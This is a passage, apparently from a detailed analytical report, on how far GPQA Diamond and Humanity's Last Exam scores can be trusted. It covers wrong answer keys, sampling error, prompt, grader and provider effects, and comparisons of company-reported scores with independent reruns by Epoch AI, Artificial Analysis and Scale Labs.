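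The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 7 to 10 points for eight models. The results table lists only seven, with gains of 7.8 to 11.5 points, and the text gives slightly different figures for several of them. The approximate size of the effect is clear, but the decimals are unreliable.

The corrections may also have made the exam easier. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly answered 43% of the altered questions in their new form, but about 24% of the others. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 52% and about 40%, respectively. The original filter could explain this, since an easy question with a wrong answer key would have passed as a hard one. The repair process could also explain it, because one of the models that proposed corrections could see earlier models' answers. Experts made the final choice, but a plausible proposal from a model may have influenced them. Having the questions repaired by experts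 who had seen no model answers would help separate the two explanations.

Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, some of them on the team that makes the Qwen models. There is no sign that this favoured their model, whose gain of 8.2 points is among the smaller ones.

The corrections changed the distances between models more than their order. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 5.1 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 on the old version of HLE and 2.4 behind on the new one. GPT-5.2's distance from Gemini 3 Pro fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. The ranking, including the top model, stayed the same except that the new version broke a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

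The corrections to HLE matter more for the confidence scores. A model that answers correctly with 95% confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 and the other models' errors also fell, so part of the models' apparent overconfidence came from mistakes in the benchmark.

Some of the 689 uncertain questions may be sound. Zhai and colleagues limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check an answer independently, and placed doubtful questions from other fields in the uncertain group. Most of the unconfirmed answers in engineering and the humanities are therefore classed as uncertain rather than wrong. In mathematics, by contrast, reviewers judged 37% of the answers wrong among questions that had failed the first check, about the same share as in biology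 and medicine. Since mathematics is HLE's largest subject, wrong answers extend well beyond the subjects FutureHouse examined.

A company that switched from HLE to HLE-Verified could report a score 8 to 11 points higher for the same model, about as much as the model would gain from search and code tools.

### What invalid questions mean at 95% on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond should contain fewer wrong reference answers than HLE, because experts generally had to confirm the answer before a question was included, and two experts seldom make the same mistake as the question writer. A handful of invalid questions would still matter now that the best models miss fewer than ten questions.

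Suppose a model answers every valid question correctly and picks at random among the four options on the invalid ones. Its expected score depends on how many of the 198 questions are invalid:

| Invalid questions | Share of Diamond | Expected score of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 96.2% |
| 20 | 10% | 92.4% |

GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% at Artificial Analysis would be a perfect result if ten questions were invalid. If only four were invalid, the model would still be getting about four valid questions wrong. Readers can't tell from the score alone how many questions are invalid.

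The top scores make high error rates unlikely. If 20 questions were invalid, a model could reach 96% only by matching most of the wrong keys. That could happen if it had learned the answers in training, since the questions have been public since 2023, or if the wrong options are the ones a well-read person would choose. If neither is true, probably ten or fewer questions are invalid.

In the second row of the table, a model that scores 97% hasn't necessarily learned more than one that scores 95%. Each question is worth half a point, so the gap is four questions, which could come entirely from luck on the invalid ones. Companies could help by publishing the questions their models miss and the models' answers. An expert should recheck the key wherever models from several companies choose the same option and the key marks it wrong. If the mistakes are scattered, the models probably still have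 something to learn.

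## Sampling error, prompts, graders and model providers

Even with a perfect answer key, a score on 198 questions is only an estimate. A model that gets 94% of GPQA Diamond right might have got 92% or 96% on another 198 questions of the same kind. The standard error measures this uncertainty. If a model answers each of *n* questions once and gets a share *p* of them right,

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

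A score of 94% on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions has a standard error of √(0.94 × 0.06/198), or 1.7 points. A score of 50% on all 2,500 HLE questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/2,500), or 1.0 point. The conventional 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors either way, or 3.3 points for the GPQA Diamond score and 2.0 points for the HLE score.

Smaller versions of HLE have larger standard errors. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 1.1 points on the text-only subset and 1.6 points on HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions. On GPQA Diamond, it is 3.6 points at the same score. That error has shrunk as scores have risen, but the gaps between the leading models have shrunk too.

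### Choice of questions and repeated runs

The formula combines two kinds of error. One comes from the choice of questions, since a different set might have suited the model better or worse. The other comes from the model's own randomness, since it may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates them:

(standard error)² = (variance between questions + average variance within a question)/*n*.

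Repeating the test reduces only the second term. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, and the variance within questions is twice the variance between them. Averaging *K* answers per question then multiplies the total variance by (1 + 2/*K*)/3. Two answers reduce it by a third and four by half, but the reduction can never exceed two-thirds. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which would achieve nearly all of that reduction. Its charts show one standard error either way, which covers about 68% of cases, not 95%.

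Repeated answers can also make a score look more precise than it is. Five runs of GPQA Diamond produce 990 answers, and using *n* = 990 gives a standard error of 0.8 points at 94%. That is too small, because the answers cover only 198 questions. Related questions cause the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. HLE's contributors wrote two or three questions each on average, and one person's questions probably resemble each other, so HLE's standard error of 1.0 point may be a slight underestimate.

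The choice of questions can matter when comparing models, even though every company uses the same 198. NIST's *New Report*, from the American standards institute, distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on these particular questions, and only the variation between runs makes it uncertain. Generalized accuracy is how well the model would do on the larger population of similar questions, so the choice of questions adds to its uncertainty. NIST analysed the results of 22 models and found that some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. The chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, so a set with more chemistry would have given lower scores.

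Most readers care about these 198 questions only as a measure of how good a model is at graduate-level science, so the relevant quantity is generalized accuracy.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models took different tests, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.4 times that of one score. On GPQA Diamond at 94%, a gap would have to reach 4.7 points to pass the conventional 95% threshold. But when both models answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of the error cancels out. If the two models have equal standard errors and their results on individual questions have a correlation of *r*, then

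standard error of the difference = standard error of one score × √(2(1 − *r*)).

With *r* = 0.5, the two standard errors are equal. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two are approximately equal on many tests. This approximation is useful because launch posts rarely include the question-by-question results needed to calculate *r*.

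Averaging repeated runs helps more when comparing two models than when measuring a single score, because the same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so most of the remaining error comes from the models' randomness. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that for a model scoring near 50%, a lead must be about 11 points to be distinguishable from noise if the analysis ignores the shared questions. Pairing the results lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

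When two models are each run once on GPQA Diamond, a lead of fewer than six questions, or 3 points, cannot pass the usual 5% significance threshold, however similar the models are. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate them. If there are five such questions and all favour the same model, the result is as lopsided as five fair coin flips landing the same way, which happens 6% of the time. With six, the chance is 3%.

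### Four prompts and their temperatures

Epoch AI compared the GPQA Diamond prompt templates in four public test programs. The programs also differ in their default temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

| Program | What the template asks for | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Step-by-step thinking | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Step-by-step thinking, then a last line in a fixed format | 0.5 |
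| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Only the letter of the chosen option as the final answer | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | A last line in a fixed format | 0.5 |

Epoch AI then tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss at high reasoning effort. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated the test with the same setup.

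The result rules out a large effect for this model, but not a small one. A single run scoring 77% has a standard error of 3 points, so a prompt that lowered the model's true score by 2 points could easily have gone unnoticed. Epoch AI also found that prompts used to matter more, before models learned to reason at length without being told to.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove randomness. At 0, a model may always get a question right if it normally does so 60% of the time, and always get one wrong if it normally gets it right 40% of the time. This turns randomness within questions into larger differences between questions, which repeated runs can't average out. It can also change the score itself, from 67% to 75% in one of Miller's examples. Epoch AI keeps each model's default temperature. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 0.6 for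 reasoning models and 0 for others, unless the model's maker recommends something else.

How strictly the grading program reads answers can affect scores more than the temperature does. Epoch AI gives no credit for a reply in the wrong format, and three older models scored 13% to 15% on GPQA Diamond as a result, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Artificial Analysis first looks for "Answer:" and a letter, and if that fails, tries eight looser patterns. These recover badly formatted answers but could occasionally find an answer where the model gave none. For example, if a reply broke off after "vitamin C.", the program could record the answer as option C.

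### What the provider changes

Many companies host the same open models, and an evaluator who rents one may not get what its developer released. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, with four runs for each, and found differences in score for every model. It retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers. The failures had several causes:

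- Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once, which affected GLM-4.6 in particular.
- Some returned empty or cut-off answers before reaching the token limit.
- Others had a lower token limit than they advertised. gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for some questions, and several providers didn't allow that many.
- Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting through the intermediary OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

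If 5% of requests fail and the model would have answered 80% of those questions correctly, its score drops by 4 points. More runs don't help if the provider keeps failing in the same way. Cut-off answers may lower the score less per failure, because they probably come mostly from the hardest questions.

Epoch AI counted failures as wrong answers when it measured the providers, but for its public results it normally reruns the test until no errors remain. Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times and doesn't publish results affected by persistent failures. These problems affect new models most, because providers are still fixing bugs when demand for scores is highest.

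A related problem with closed models is that another model may answer some of the questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the HLE questions in its place. Opus 4.8 scored about 7 points lower overall. If the gap was similar on those questions, the substitution lowered Fable 5's score by about 0.6 points.

### How a language model marks HLE

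On HLE, the grader receives the question, the model's full reply and the reference answer. Suppose the invented coronene question has the reference answer "20" and a model replies "twenty arrangements", with an explanation and a confidence of 90%. The grader picks out "twenty" as the final answer, explains whether it differs meaningfully from "20", marks it correct and copies down the 90%. If the reply gives no confidence, the grader records 100%, which can make a model that doesn't follow the format look overconfident.

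The official instructions forbid the grader to solve the problem itself or to argue for another answer, so it has to follow the answer key even where the key is wrong. Not having to solve the problems also makes grading much easier than taking the exam. GPT-4o, which scored 2.7% on HLE, graded the test for Artificial Analysis until August 2026.

Grading still requires some judgment. The instructions allow "a small margin of error for numerical problems" without defining it, but also tell the grader to reject any inconsistency. If the reference answer is 6.58 and the model gives 6.6, one grader might accept the answer and another might reject it.

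Artificial Analysis uses the official instructions but replaces the organisers' grader, o3-mini, with GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort, which it chose for its agreement with human judgments. Both graders are OpenAI models, so they could favour OpenAI's models over its competitors'. On its test of office work, Artificial Analysis uses three graders from different companies to reduce such bias. The risk is smaller on HLE, because comparing an answer with a key leaves less room for bias than rating an essay.

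The switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Luna took effect on 6 August 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that most models' scores on its Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, with a slight increase overall, and that the same models stayed at the top. The largest increase was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2. These figures are weak evidence of how HLE scores changed, because the same update also changed the graders of two other tests and the version of a third. Changes in HLE also have little effect on the Index. At HLE's 10% weight in the September version, a 2.5-point rise on HLE would add only 0.25 points.

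Claude Fable 5's scores allow a more direct, though imperfect, comparison of the graders. The model scored 53% on HLE in June, with GPT-4o as the grader. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* listed it at 55.5% later in August, under the new grader. The rise of about 2.5 points equals about 54 of the 2,158 text-only questions. If Artificial Analysis regraded the old answers, the whole rise came from the grader, but if it ran the model again, chance or changes to the service could explain part of it.

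### The smallest difference worth attention

When one evaluator has run two models once each under the same settings, a gap between their scores deserves attention if it is at least about two standard errors of a single score. That is about 3 points on GPQA Diamond for models scoring near 94%, and about 2 points on HLE for models scoring near 50%.

The threshold can be lower when scores are averaged over several runs. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% on GPQA Diamond must be such an average, since no whole number of correct answers out of 198 gives that percentage. If averaging helps as much as it did on HumanEval, the threshold on GPQA Diamond falls to between 1 and 2 points. A gap that small is only two or three questions, so a few wrong reference answers could account for it.

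Scores from different evaluators need a wider margin, because the prompt, provider and grader may all differ. If changing the grader can move an HLE score by 2.5 points, a gap of less than 4 or 5 points between two evaluators' scores is weak evidence that one model is better. Published standard errors rarely include these effects. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that standard errors from typical test pipelines were 40% to 60% too small.

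HLE scores give a buyer no reason to prefer either of the top two models on the August leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 (55.5%) and Claude Opus 5 (54.9%). The gap of 0.6 points, or 13 questions, is well below the 2-point threshold. A 13-question lead would be significant only if the two models' results differed on fewer than about 44 of the 2,158 questions. Each model missed more than 950, and even two runs of the same model would probably differ on more than 44. Opus 5 scored 54.4% at a slightly lower effort setting, a difference almost as large as the gap between the two models. Anthropic reported Fable 5 ahead by 0.2 points without tools and Opus 5 ahead by 0.8 with them.

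## Self-reported scores against independent reruns

When an outside evaluator repeats a company's closed-book test, the result is usually within 2 points of the launch score, and more often below it than above. That is a good record for self-reported scores. However, there is at least one large exception, and almost none of the evidence covers tool-assisted scores.

### Who reruns the tests

Epoch AI reruns GPQA Diamond, Scale Labs runs HLE, and Artificial Analysis has run both. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* does not list HLE among the internal evaluations.

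| Evaluator | Questions | Tools | Answers per question | Ties to the companies tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | GPQA Diamond | None mentioned | Usually 16 | OpenAI funded its FrontierMath test |
| Artificial Analysis | GPQA Diamond; text-only HLE; since October 2026, HLE-Diamond | None on HLE-Diamond; none mentioned for the others | One on HLE; apparently several on GPQA Diamond | Launched a test with Google DeepMind; had early access to Claude Fable 5 |
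| Scale Labs | All 2,500 public HLE questions | None mentioned | Apparently one | Scale AI co-created HLE; Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025 |

Scale Labs don't give a number of runs, but their margins of error match what one answer per question would give. A score of 54.8% on 2,500 questions has a 95% margin of 1.95 points, and the leaderboard lists 1.94. Scale Labs rank models cautiously, moving a model down one place only for each rival whose whole interval lies above its own. The models in positions two to six, with scores from 46.5% down to 44.3%, therefore share second place.

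Epoch AI gives every model the same GPQA prompt, with no worked examples and no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a question). It publishes the models' answers in a log viewer, where anyone who doubts a score can read them. The viewer is behind a CAPTCHA meant to keep the questions out of training data.

Philanthropic grants and donations pay for most of Epoch AI's benchmarking, and some projects have dedicated grants or commissions. Vellum, a software company that blogs about model launches, repeats Epoch AI's disclosure that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a math test, and has exclusive access to part of it. This arrangement doesn't directly affect GPQA, which Epoch AI didn't write.

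Artificial Analysis announced a partnership with Google DeepMind in November 2026 for a test of office work with complex visual files. Early access to models may matter more than the partnership, because a company could withdraw that access from an evaluator whose results it disliked. The HLE scores show no sign of such pressure, since Artificial Analysis gives recent Claude models slightly lower scores than Anthropic does.

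### Eight pairs of GPQA scores

Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with published figures for eight models. It took one model from each developer, the best among those it had run itself. For each pair it calculated

*z* = (reported score − Epoch AI's score) / Epoch AI's standard error.

For GPT-5, this is (85.7 − 84.5)/2.2, or 0.55. The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two figures differed only by chance. Epoch AI used the usual 5% threshold.

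| Model | Reported | Epoch AI | Gap (points) | Standard error | *z* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
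| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

None of the differences is significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic over-estimation is rare. The Mistral row isn't evidence about self-reported scores, because Mistral published no GPQA score for the model. Epoch AI instead used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

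The test was unlikely to detect modest inflation. It flagged a gap only if the gap reached 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. With a standard error of 2.7 points, it would flag a real inflation of 3 points only about one time in five.

This also weakens Epoch AI's finding of no evidence that any company inflated its score with an undisclosed majority vote. An advantage like the 6.6 points that Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently gained from parallel sampling would probably have shown up, but a majority vote can add much less than that. A vote over 64 answers raised o1's score on this test by only 0.7 points, which would probably have gone unnoticed.

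Six of the seven companies' own figures are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap is 1.1 points. If each figure were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, six or more of the seven would be higher one time in 16.

### An error term that is too wide

Epoch AI's standard error includes the uncertainty from which questions were chosen for the test. If the company and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, that uncertainty cancels out when their scores are compared, and only the settings and the model's randomness can make the scores differ.

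The error term seems too wide for this purpose. If it were right, two or three of the eight gaps should exceed one standard error. Two equal it and none exceeds it.

The figures for GPT-5 allow a rough correction. A single run at 84.5% on 198 questions has a standard error of 2.57 points, and Epoch AI's figure after repeated runs is 2.2. If there were 16 runs, the part due to the choice of questions and the part due to randomness between runs satisfy

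(question part)² + (run part)² = 2.57²

(question part)² + (run part)²/16 = 2.2².

Variation between runs accounts for about 1.4 points of uncertainty, and the choice of questions accounts for 2.2. The uncertainty from the choice of questions is irrelevant to the comparison with OpenAI, and Epoch AI's 16 runs reduce the run-to-run uncertainty in its score to about 0.3 points.

The run-to-run noise in OpenAI's score depends on how many runs it averaged. No whole number of correct answers across one or two runs of 198 questions gives 85.7%, so the score needs at least three runs. The standard error of the gap is 0.9 points with three runs and 0.5 with 16, which makes the 1.2-point gap 1.4 to 2.5 standard errors instead of 0.55.

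By the same arithmetic, Google's 86.4% is the only score from the other companies that could come from a single run. Epoch AI's results for Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro look like single runs, because each score corresponds to a whole number of questions and the standard errors are as large as one run would give. Allowing for this, the average gap of 1.1 points has a standard error of 0.5 to 0.6, assuming that run noise makes up a similar share of the error for all these models.

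That puts the average about two standard errors above zero, at the edge of conventional significance. Epoch AI's data are therefore more consistent with a small, fairly widespread excess in company-reported scores than one would conclude from its eight separate tests. The estimate is weak evidence, because it relies on rounded numbers and a guess about the number of runs.

The excess, if real, is about two questions and could arise without dishonesty. A company can choose a prompt that suits its model, while Epoch AI uses one prompt for all models. Failed requests and badly formatted answers also lower the scores outside testers measure. Epoch AI acknowledges that it assumes its own results are correct in this test, so the test would miss a bias in its method.

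### Ten points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The study includes only one model per company, which leaves out most of what each company has published. Anthropic's entry is Claude Opus 4.1, so the study omits a mismatch that Epoch AI records elsewhere for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version released on 22 October 2024, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points.

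The study's own test gives *z* = 3.3 and *p* ≈ 0.001, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. Epoch AI attributes it to different evaluation settings, and adds that evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature, which makes the exact cause hard to find.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not reason at length by default, so the prompt probably mattered more than it does for later models. But a 10-point difference is well above the noisy 6-point range that Epoch AI found for gpt-oss. Epoch AI's strict rule on answer format may also have lowered the model's score. Readers should be able to check in the public logs how often that happened, but they would also need Anthropic's prompt and answers to explain the rest of the difference.

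A smaller complaint concerns Google. In *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that two Gemini models scored 3 to 4 points below Google's figures of 82.8% and 86.4%, both on Artificial Analysis' site and in a rerun with OpenAI's public test program. The 86.4% figure matches Google's claim for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Epoch AI measured at 84.8%. All three outside results for that model are below Google's, but they differ from each other by 1 to 3 points. The post doesn't include exact scores or the number of runs, so it is weak evidence about the size of the gap.

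Epoch AI's conclusion that large overestimates are rare still seems right for 2025, but any particular launch figure, especially an older one, could be off by more than a few points.

### Smaller gaps in 2026

Epoch AI has kept testing new models, and LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, republishes many of the scores. Two of them can be compared with the developers' own figures. Moonshot reported 93.5% for Kimi K3 at maximum reasoning effort, and Epoch AI measured 93.1% at the same setting, with a standard error of 1.5 points. According to Vellum, OpenAI reported 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI measured 95.8%.

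A third organisation, Artificial Analysis, also tested GPT-6 Astra and measured 96.3% at the second-highest effort setting and 96.1% at the highest. OpenAI's self-reported score falls between the other two organisations' figures.

The gaps for Kimi K3 (0.4 points) and GPT-6 Astra (0.2 points) each amount to less than one question. They are smaller than the 1.1-point average in the earlier comparison, but that is no evidence of more careful reporting, because these two models missed fewer questions, which leaves less room for a gap. In Epoch AI's runs, the seven earlier models missed about 23% of the questions, and their average gap was about 5% of those errors. Kimi K3 missed 6.9% and GPT-6 Astra 4.2%, and their gaps are again about 5% of their errors. This agreement is partly luck, since there are only two pairs and the scores are noisy.

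The Kimi K3 results also show how easily a rerun can mislead if it tests only one effort setting. Epoch AI's score for the model at low effort was 84.8%, almost 9 points away from Moonshot's claim, even though the claim was accurate.

### When outsiders can't reach the same model

A rerun checks a launch figure only if it tests the same system. This was difficult with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes how Anthropic screened each prompt with classifiers that looked for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI engineering. Through the API, a flagged question got a refusal. An evaluator could count the refusal as a failure or send the question to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

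Vals AI published two GPQA Diamond scores for the model. The model ranked second with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 was used as a fallback, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. If both scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8 supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers in the higher one.

The higher score reflects what a customer with the fallback would receive, and the lower one mainly reflects how many questions the classifiers blocked, so neither measures how well Fable 5 itself can answer the questions. Anthropic could also retune the classifiers at any time, and the same rerun a month later might then give a different result.

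Artificial Analysis also used the fallback and recorded it on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts for 30 days, and ARC Prize would not expose its private questions. HLE's organisers would face the same choice if they wanted to test such a model on their private set.

### Closed-book reruns of HLE

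For HLE, five models have a closed-book company figure and an outside result that can be set beside it:

| Model | Company | Outside rerun | Gap (points) | Source and conditions of the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.8% | 25.3% | −0.5 | HLE's organisers; all questions |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 39.0% | +1.0 | Zhai and colleagues; text-only, average of five answers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | About 46% | About +4 | Artificial Analysis, June 2026; text-only, GPT-4o as grader |
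| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5% | 55.5% | +1.0 | Artificial Analysis, August 2026; text-only, fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 54.9% | +1.4 | Artificial Analysis, August 2026; text-only |

Four of the five gaps are under 2 points, too small to deserve attention on HLE. The exception is Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* puts its outside score more than 7 points below Fable 5's 53%, but that score dates from before Artificial Analysis replaced its grader. Fable 5's score rose by about 2.5 points between June and August. The same increase for Opus 4.8 would reduce its gap to between 1 and 2 points, in line with the others.

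The difference in question sets has the opposite effect. GPT-5 scored a point higher on the text-only subset than on the whole exam. If Claude models do the same, and Anthropic tested them on all 2,500 questions, the gaps for Fable 5 and Opus 5 are closer to 2.0 and 2.4 points. The answers from Opus 4.8 account for about 0.6 points of Fable 5's gap. The remaining gap for each model is around the threshold at which a difference is worth noticing, and a stricter grader could produce it.

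These pairs suggest that closed-book HLE claims are reliable to within 2 or 3 points, though the evidence is mainly about Anthropic, which made four of the five models. Researchers at Alibaba, a competitor, reran Opus 4.6, so the closeness of their score to Anthropic's is reassuring.

### Who checks the scores with tools?

None of the three evaluators appears to rerun the tool-assisted HLE scores that most launch posts lead with. Epoch AI doesn't run HLE itself, Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond without tools, and Scale Labs' description of its method doesn't mention tools. The seven highest scores in AI Stats' HLE table are all tool-assisted and self-reported.

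Some outside researchers have tested models on HLE with search. Han and colleagues ran Perplexity's agents and Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch, but both groups were studying leaked answers, and neither checked a leading company's headline score. Other reruns may exist, but they don't appear in the leaderboards most readers consult.

Outside evidence supports a closed-book score of about 55% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports a further 8.4 points with tools, and that gain depends on its own search engine, blocklist, token budget and review of transcripts. The closed-book record gives some reason to trust Anthropic's account, but a tool-assisted test involves many more choices, and each can change the score without anyone cheating.

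The few repeated measurements confirm that these choices matter. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.5% with tools in Anthropic's launch table, the figure AI Stats lists, and 63.9% in Anthropic's later system card for Opus 5, a trivial difference. GPT-5's two scores with tools are much further apart, at 35.2% from OpenAI and 41.7% in Moonshot's table, probably mostly because the setups differed. A gap of less than about 5 points between two companies' tool-assisted scores is therefore a poor reason to prefer one model.

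An outside evaluator could improve on this without copying each company's setup. For GDPval-AA, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis gives every model the same page reader, code sandbox and search engine, which returns the top five results. Running HLE this way would at least show which model does best with the same tools, though it wouldn't reproduce the launch scores, because companies train their models with their own. The evaluator would also have to block copies of the exam and check the transcripts for leaks.

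Cost may be the main obstacle to independent reruns. At Anthropic's limit of a million tokens per question, running all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam could take up to 2.5 billion tokens per model, although models usually stop well short of their limit. A random sample of 500 questions would cut the cost to a fifth. A score of 65% on that sample would have a standard error of 2.1 points, small enough to detect a 5-point discrepancy more often than not.

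### Two tests leave the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis combines its tests into an Intelligence Index, which many readers use to summarize how capable a model is. On 4 September 2026 it removed GPQA Diamond from the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) called the test "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated", meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them.

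The same update was meant to make the index harder to game. It doubled the weight of tests with private questions or solutions, to 40% of the index. GPQA's questions are public, but the announcement cites saturation as the reason for dropping it, so the removal isn't an accusation that companies had trained on the answers.

In October, version 5.0 of the index replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond, at the same weight of 10%. Artificial Analysis describes the new set as a cleaned and refined version of the exam, so the likely reason for the change is that many answers in the original were disputed. The change doesn't make gaming harder, because HLE-Diamond's questions are also public.

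It also reverses Artificial Analysis's earlier policy of using only HLE's text questions, which was meant to allow comparison of as many models as possible. On HLE-Diamond, a model that can't read images receives only the text of the 272 image questions but is scored on all 1,000 questions. If it answered half of the text questions correctly, it would score about 36%, plus whatever it gained by guessing on the image questions.

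The effect on comparisons over time is small for GPQA Diamond, because Artificial Analysis still runs the test on new models and publishes the results separately. It has not committed to doing the same for HLE, and it warns that HLE and HLE-Diamond scores are not directly comparable. Converting between the two requires models with scores on both, and the conversion will still depend on how well each model reads images.

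The index itself is harder to follow because the set of tests it combines changes. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led it with 64.9 points, when it combined ten tests. In August, Claude Opus 5 led with 63, when it combined nine, so the lower score doesn't mean that the best models had become worse. Artificial Analysis updates its published results when it changes the method, so scores on its current page are comparable with each other, but an index score in an old article comes from the version used at the time.

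Epoch AI's Capabilities Index fits a statistical model to 59 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and superseded versions of FrontierMath, and places 264 models on one scale. GPQA Diamond can still help place older models relative to each other, although it can't separate the leading models of late 2026.

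## Comparing the launch tables of autumn 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September with a results table that showed three Claude models ahead of it on HLE. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the new model at 57.2% with tools and Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released the same week, at 65.0%. In October, Moonshot reported 70.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. All three scores are "with tools", but the published descriptions of the test settings range from detailed to almost nonexistent.

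| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 93.7% in OpenAI's table; none in Anthropic's summary table | — |
| HLE, no tools | Not stated | 60.9% | — |
| HLE, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| HLE question set | Not stated | All 2,500 | All 2,500 |
| Tools | Not stated | Search, page fetching and code; 1 million tokens | Not recorded |
| Answers per question | Not stated | Average of five trials | Not recorded |
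| Reasoning effort | Whichever scored highest | Maximum | Maximum |
| Grader | Not stated | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not recorded |

The Kimi column comes from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which summarises Moonshot's launch table and its footnote. A dash in this column means that LLM Reference doesn't give the value. Its list covers only HLE with tools, and Moonshot may have published settings that LLM Reference didn't record.

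Fable 5.1's lead of 7.8 points over Astra is larger than the 5 points or so that differences in setup can easily produce. Fable 5.1 probably does score higher, since OpenAI had no reason to handicap its own model. The size of the lead is less certain, because GPT-5 with tools also scored lower in OpenAI's setup than in Moonshot's table.

The GPQA scores in OpenAI's table are too close to rank most of the models. Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.7 points, or one to two questions, and the whole row spans 3.4 points, or about seven questions. OpenAI doesn't give a source for the Claude scores, which can't come from the summary tables in Anthropic's July and September system cards because neither table has a GPQA row. The source matters for Fable because its score depends heavily on how the evaluator treats questions that Fable's safeguards block.

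### Why Claude Opus 5 has two scores

OpenAI's table gives Claude Opus 5 63.6% on HLE with tools, while Anthropic's July card gives 64.7%. Both figures come from Anthropic, whose system card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, lists Opus 5 at 63.6%. The card's scores for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 in the same row also match OpenAI's exactly. OpenAI almost certainly copied the row from this card, which was then Anthropic's newest document.

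The real question is why Anthropic's own figure changed in under six weeks. Its scores for Fable 5 changed too:

| Model | No tools, July | No tools, September | With tools, July | With tools, September | Change in tool gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 56.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 8.4 to 7.0 points |
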